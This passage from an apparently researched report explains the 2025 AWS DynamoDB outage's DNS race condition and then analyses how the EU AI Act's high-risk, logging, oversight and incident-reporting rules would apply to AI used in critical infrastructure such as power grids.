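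The fault began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a machine. DynamoDB has many machines, and they change constantly, so AWS automated the DNS entries. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect, so that the work would continue if one copy failed.

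Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the one in force. After applying it, the Enactor deleted much older plans. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks its plan, which is newer than the one in force, and is then delayed | |
| 2 | Still delayed | Applies a much newer plan |
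| 3 | Writes its old plan over the newer one, relying on the earlier check | |
| 4 | | Deletes plans much older than its own, including the one now in force |

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region, so programs that looked up the name found an empty record. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand. This was a race condition, like the fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software in 2003, but here both programs did what their designers had intended.

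The record was empty from 23:48 Pacific time until 02:25, but the disruption lasted well into the next afternoon. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through leases and needs DynamoDB to renew them regularly. Many leases expired during the night. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had so many to renew that some expired again before it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the servers that managed the leases.

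A backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual servers. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, tested machines that were running but not yet reachable and wrongly marked them as faulty. The test results alternated between failure and success, so the load balancers repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. At 09:36 engineers switched off this automatic failover, and capacity returned. The failover was meant to route traffic around faults but had made this one worse, as a mechanism with the same purpose did at Microsoft a year later.

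### What publication makes possible

The AWS review is specific enough for others to use. An engineer at another company can search for the same mistake of checking a condition and acting on it much later without checking again. A researcher can write the four steps as a small formal model and use a computer to search for other harmful orderings. Customers can judge whether the remedies fit the cause. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide and promised to correct the race condition and add protection against wrong plans before switching either back on. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove during failover.

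Even so, the company chose what to reveal. The review does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs to find out.

Disclosure after the November outages was uneven. Microsoft issued a 15-page final report eight days after its outage began. L3Harris took seventeen days to publish two paragraphs, and JPMorgan and the NSA each gave a public explanation of about one sentence. The dispute over AI has lasted longest for the outages with the shortest explanations. A bank could settle much of it by stating which change preceded the outage, why staff made it, who or what wrote and approved it, and how long staff tested it.

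American law has no general duty to publish the cause of an outage. Several bodies can compel some of the information.

| Body | What it can require | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committees of Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | They need political will, and a refusal can take years to resolve |
| Department of Transportation's inspector general | Documents from contractors such as L3Harris | Generally cannot force a contractor's employee to testify |
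| National Transportation Safety Board | Evidence and testimony | Concentrates on accidents and serious incidents, not cancelled flights |
| Federal bank regulators | Notice of a serious outage within 36 hours, including one from a failed upgrade, and access to records | What they learn is usually confidential |
| Federal Communications Commission | Reports of large outages from telephone companies and some other carriers | Reports are confidential, and cloud and email services are outside the rules |
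| Securities and Exchange Commission | Disclosure of important events to investors | Rules on cyber incidents aim mainly at intrusions, and a technical cause may not matter to investors |
| Federal Trade Commission | Special reports from most companies, though not banks | Has used the power mainly to study competition and consumer protection |

The inspector general could therefore obtain L3Harris's logs but might not be able to make the technician explain them. A congressional committee could demand both the logs and an explanation. Microsoft and Amazon face no comparable specialist investigator. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined a 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, might have partly served that role, but it dealt with security incidents and could not issue subpoenas. The government dismissed its members in January 2025.

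Compulsory publication has drawbacks. It can reveal a weakness to attackers before everyone has fixed it, and a company that expects lawsuits may have its lawyers write the review. As a compromise, companies could give a regulator the full record quickly and publish a shorter account once the fix is in place. Regulators could then count outages, compare their causes, and see how many followed an urgent patch.

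The FAA may not need a new law for its own network. Its next contract could give it ownership of the logs and the right to read them as they arrive and interview the people who do the work. But its bargaining position is weak because it has no easy alternatives to L3Harris, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

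## The EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires some suppliers and users of AI to record what a system does, explain its limits, put competent people in charge of it and report serious incidents. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including certain safety systems in power grids, road traffic and other infrastructure. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027, so there are no results to judge them by yet, but the text indicates what information they would reveal and to whom.

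### When a system counts as high-risk

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, this definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The second covers AI systems that suppliers intend as safety components for running road traffic, essential digital services such as cloud computing, or supplies of electricity, gas, heating and water. These uses are listed because, according to Recital 55, a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. The recital describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure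 does not need in order to function. Its examples are fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure.

A system is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure may endanger people or property. Under a July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

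The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the category narrowly. To fall within it, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has formally identified under a 2022 directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system is outside the category if its user lacks this designation.

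| High-risk, according to the draft | Not high-risk, according to the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage, so that operators can switch loads |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, where separate safety systems exist |
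| Translating between a transport control centre and drivers | Forecasting imbalances on the grid, even though errors could affect its stability |

The two examples in the first row are hard to tell apart. The Commission reasons that the outage warning is one precaution among several and leaves the action to the operator. If FirstEnergy's alarm processor had been a learned model, it could have gone in either the left or the right column, because it supported decisions about grid stability but only issued warnings, while separate relays protected the lines from damage. In 2003 those relays protected the lines by disconnecting them, which spread the blackout.

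The last row fits poorly with the amended law. If a forecast error could destabilise the grid, the forecast's failure would arguably endanger health and safety, which is enough to make it a safety component whatever its purpose. The Commission excludes the forecast because it sees no direct link to harm, but a court might disagree. The opening part of the same guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*.

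### Which of the earlier failures it would cover

The table supposes that similar systems had been operating in the EU with the whole Act in force.

| Case | Would the infrastructure category apply? |
| --- | --- |
| FirstEnergy's alarm processor, 2003 | No, because it followed fixed rules |
| The selling program in the flash crash, 2010 | No, because it followed a fixed rule, and Annex III does not list securities trading |
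| Epic's sepsis model | No, but it would probably be high-risk as a medical device |
| Britain's flight-plan program, 2023 | No, because it followed fixed rules, and aviation has its own safety law |
| Disconnections in Spain and Virginia, 2024–26 | No, because the protective controls followed fixed rules |
| Waymo's cars, 2025 | Probably not, because vehicles have their own approval law |
| Microsoft, the FAA and Amazon, 2025–26 | No, because conventional software or equipment failed |

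The infrastructure category would therefore have revealed almost nothing in these cases. A supplier that replaced one of the fixed-rule grid programs with a learned model might come under the Act, even if the new program did the same job and failed less often. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, which is some reason to treat them differently, but Virginia's utilities could not inspect the data centres' dip counters because they did not know about them.

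### What suppliers and users must do

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Most duties fall on the provider.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, test the result, and revise the analysis when it learns something new from experience. Providers of infrastructure systems generally carry out the required assessment themselves, and no outside body checks the system before it goes on sale.

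Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can later identify dangerous situations and monitor how the systems perform. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request logs from the provider. For most of these systems, the Act does not specify exactly what to record. A log that listed every recommendation but not the data behind it would be of limited use to an investigator.

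Under Article 13, the instructions given to the deployer must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, how to interpret its output and what maintenance it needs. These instructions resemble the model card that American hospitals are about to lose, and they have the same weakness, because the developer supplies the figures in both.

Article 14 sets requirements for human oversight, though the Act does not ban full automation. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

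Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report an incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, but within two days if it involves such a disruption. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

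The word "irreversible" could exclude much of what this reporting duty seems meant to cover. Spain's transmission grid was running again about fifteen and a half hours after the 2025 blackout. If an AI system had caused a similar blackout, its provider might argue that the disruption was reversible. The event could still count as a serious incident because of deaths or serious damage, but then the longer deadlines would apply. Under the AI Act, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

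### Three exceptions for infrastructure

Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover the critical-infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. Article 27 also exempts these systems from the fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies must consider whom a high-risk system could harm, and how, before using it.

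These two exceptions matter little in most cases, because a control system that protects a water main does not make decisions about individuals. They matter more when a system rations a service. Suppose a grid operator is short of power and uses AI to choose which districts to disconnect. A household with a ventilator at home would have no right under the AI Act to learn why its district was disconnected first, and the operator would not have to assess beforehand how its choices affect such households.

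The third exception concerns registration. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in a largely public EU database, but under Article 49, providers of infrastructure systems use national registers instead. The main argument for this is that a public list could help an attacker choose a target. The drawback is that nobody automatically gets a European overview. If one company sold the same tool in fifteen countries, its entries could be spread over fifteen registers. Under the amended Act, national authorities also supervise infrastructure systems, even when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. In most other areas, the EU's central AI Office supervises such systems.

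An EU-wide register open only to regulators would address the security concern and still show where a product was on sale. It would reveal a monoculture only if it also listed each product's users.

### Dates and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including those used in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard on quality management for high-risk systems.

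A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private grid company that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for many years without following these rules, while another company that installs a similar new product two months later would have to follow them. It is unclear how much retraining amounts to a significant change. A model retrained every month could behave very differently after three years even if nobody had redesigned it.

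### A tool that recommends switching

Suppose a company sells a machine-learning model that advises the control room of a national transmission grid. When a line is close to overload, the model recommends which circuit breakers to open or close to reroute power. A human operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. The grid company is a designated critical entity and starts using the model in 2028.

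Whether the tool is high-risk depends largely on how its supplier describes it. It has a safety function if its stated purpose is to prevent overloads that could damage equipment or injure people, but the supplier can call it optimisation if the stated purpose is to reduce the cost of congestion. The grid company could reply that the tool still qualifies as high-risk because a failure, such as a bad switching action, might cause a blackout. The supplier could answer that the relays and the human operator would prevent physical harm. The draft guidelines support the argument about the relays, because they treat an independent backup as relevant. They offer less support for the argument about the operator, because they also state that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement.

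If the tool is high-risk, the duties divide as follows.

| Duty | On the supplier | On the grid company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Analyse foreseeable errors, such as advice based on an outdated line status | Follow the instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Logging | Build in automatic records | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
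| Information | State the tool's accuracy and the conditions in which it may fail | Tell affected staff that they will be working with the tool |
| Oversight | Make it possible to understand, reject and stop the tool | Assign trained operators with authority to overrule it |
| Faults | Monitor performance and correct problems | Suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority if the tool appears to pose a risk |
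| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the authority | Inform the supplier first, then the authority |

These duties would give the grid company much more information than FirstEnergy had about its alarm software. But nobody would have to tell the public that the tool exists or which grid it advises. The supplier would not have to tell the grid company how many neighbouring grid operators rely on the same model. The AI Act does not require either company to explain the tool's behaviour to those neighbours, although separate European rules oblige grid operators to coordinate actions that affect each other. If the tool recommends a dangerous action and the operator rejects it, the near miss does not count as a serious incident. The supplier might learn of it through its own monitoring, but the other companies using the tool might not.

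If the tool is not a safety component, almost none of these duties apply. The provider does not have to register it or justify to anyone its conclusion that the tool falls outside the category. A provider faces stricter requirements if it accepts that its system falls within Annex III but claims an exemption because the task is minor, for example purely preparatory. It must then record its reasoning and register the system.

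If the grid company buys a forecasting tool and adapts it to recommend safety-critical switching, it becomes the provider. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Since the 2026 amendment, the supplier can be fined for refusing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the terms of sale may let it withhold the known failure modes.

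A grid company that develops its own AI tool would normally be both provider and deployer. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, asked the Commission to confirm this and to clarify whether such a company must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 already exempts critical infrastructure systems from that assessment.

### Parts and their interactions

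The Act assesses a system by its purpose, but widespread failures often come from several systems acting together. Suppose five companies each control 200,000 heat pumps and switch them on when electricity is cheap. At 3 kilowatts per pump, each company controls 600 megawatts. If all five use the same price forecast and it wrongly predicts a cheap hour, 3,000 megawatts of demand could appear almost at once, equal to the largest sudden loss of supply that continental Europe keeps reserves to cover. A mistake by any one company would add a manageable 600 megawatts, so a provider could reasonably conclude that its own system endangers nobody.

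According to the Florence School of Regulation, stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of a safety component too narrow because it may leave out promising uses of AI, such as managing demand. The heat-pump programs would be an example. Eurelectric, by contrast, wants the high-risk class limited to AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, arguing that a broader reading would add paperwork without making anyone safer. That argument is reasonable for a program that sorts meter photographs, but weaker for programs that each control hundreds of megawatts, where the danger depends on how many there are and how similar they are.

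The Act covers some combinations of AI systems. Under the draft guidelines, AI systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose, including agents that coordinate their actions, count as one system. This prevents a supplier from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a dangerous product into modules that look harmless. The rule does not cover the five heat-pump companies, which have no joint purpose and may not know of one another's software. Article 9 also limits a provider's risk analysis to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, and a provider cannot redesign its competitors' products.

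Other EU laws fill part of the gap, and they also apply to fixed-rule software. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* notes that the laws on resilience, cybersecurity and energy remain in force during the postponement. The resilience directive requires critical entities to assess how they depend on other sectors and how other sectors depend on them. The cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers most utilities. Their managers must approve measures against risk and examine the security of suppliers, including AI suppliers. Modulos' *AI governance for utilities from the grid to the customer*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, gives the first deadlines for reporting a significant incident as 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice.

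NIS2 may therefore give authorities faster and broader reports than the AI Act. Under NIS2, a blackout does not have to be irreversible to count as a significant incident. But each company assesses its own dependencies. The common price forecast in the example could go unnoticed unless an authority compares those assessments and looks for shared suppliers and settings.

The Act's rules on "systemic risk" cover only large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment in the code, under which developers of these models must decide who within the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks such risks. These rules could help if many utilities built their tools on one general-purpose model, because the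 Act's recitals list disruption of critical sectors among the possible harms. But a specialised grid model would not pose systemic risk in the Act's sense, even if every control room in Europe used it.

### Oversight and blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the crew had to take control of an aircraft whose behaviour they did not understand.

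The operator of the switching tool is in a similar position. She has formal authority to reject any recommendation, so if she accepts a bad one, the log will record her decision, but it may not show that she had forty seconds to decide or that the previous 200 recommendations had been sound.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it as expected. The requirement can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system seem acceptable and shifts responsibility away from those who chose it. Green proposed that before an agency puts an algorithm into service, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The experiments with clinicians who followed biased advice support his doubts.

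Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 places the first duty on the provider, who must design the system so that a person can oversee it. The deployer must then supply training, authority and support. If the operator had forty seconds and no explanation, a regulator could find that the companies had broken the law. The Act therefore differs from a policy that only puts a person in the loop, and it could help an operator whose employer blames her.

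How much the Act helps will depend on whether anyone measures human oversight. Suppose an AI tool makes 3,000 recommendations a year and 1% of them are unsafe. Operators who reject 80% of the unsafe ones will carry out six a year, and operators who reject 40% will carry out eighteen. The Act sets no minimum rejection rate. A company could estimate its operators' rate by giving them unsafe recommendations on a simulator, and an authority or a future standard could require it to report the result. Without such a test, a company may be able to show that it trained its operators but not that they can catch errors.

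In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that the kind of oversight should depend on the task. Under their proposal, actions that take milliseconds would be fully automated within fixed limits, people would supervise the AI during steady operation and be able to interrupt it, and decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring or reconfiguring a network, would require human approval. In a crisis, they say, people should set the AI's goals and limits. They accept that stress and too much information impair human judgement then, but they expect AI to do badly too when events differ from its training data.

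Under this scheme, the switching tool needs human approval when operators have minutes to decide. During the last 90 seconds of the Iberian blackout, approval would have been a formality. The scheme works only if somebody decides in advance when the system should change modes and the operators can tell which mode it is in.

The AI Act does not settle who pays for the damage either. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's revised product-liability rules now cover software, but the Florence School notes that they do not cover harm such as a faulty AI tool damaging a grid. A grid company would have to rely on national law, which differs between countries, and on its contract with the supplier.

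### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no general law comparable to the AI Act. Some sectors have binding rules, such as NERC's reliability standards, but most federal guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the standards agency NIST. It helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks but sets no limits. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published another voluntary framework, which divides responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. It recommends that operators monitor how AI performs, share the results with developers and tell the public how they use it. This last recommendation goes further than the AI Act, which exempts infrastructure from public registration.

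In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published joint principles on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, to use it only where it has a clear advantage over established methods, to test and govern it, and to keep people responsible for safety. They also advise operators to ask suppliers whether a product contains AI and whether it can be switched off, to practise working without AI, and to make sure equipment reaches a safe state if the AI fails. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

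The principles address gaps in the AI Act. They apply whether or not the switching tool legally counts as a safety component, and their advice to practise manual control follows Bainbridge's 1983 recommendation. But they create no right to information, so a small utility that asks a large supplier how its model fails may get no answer. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide that information.

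In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems that they still have. They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI helps run power, water and communications networks, and its data centres need all three. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse a decision.

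Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies apply established methods for introducing new technology into critical systems. They put most emphasis on adopting resilience measures now, while investment is high enough to cover the cost and before AI becomes so embedded that mistakes are prohibitively expensive to correct. The EU's exemption for older systems illustrates their concern, because every tool that a private European utility installs before December 2027 can remain outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design.
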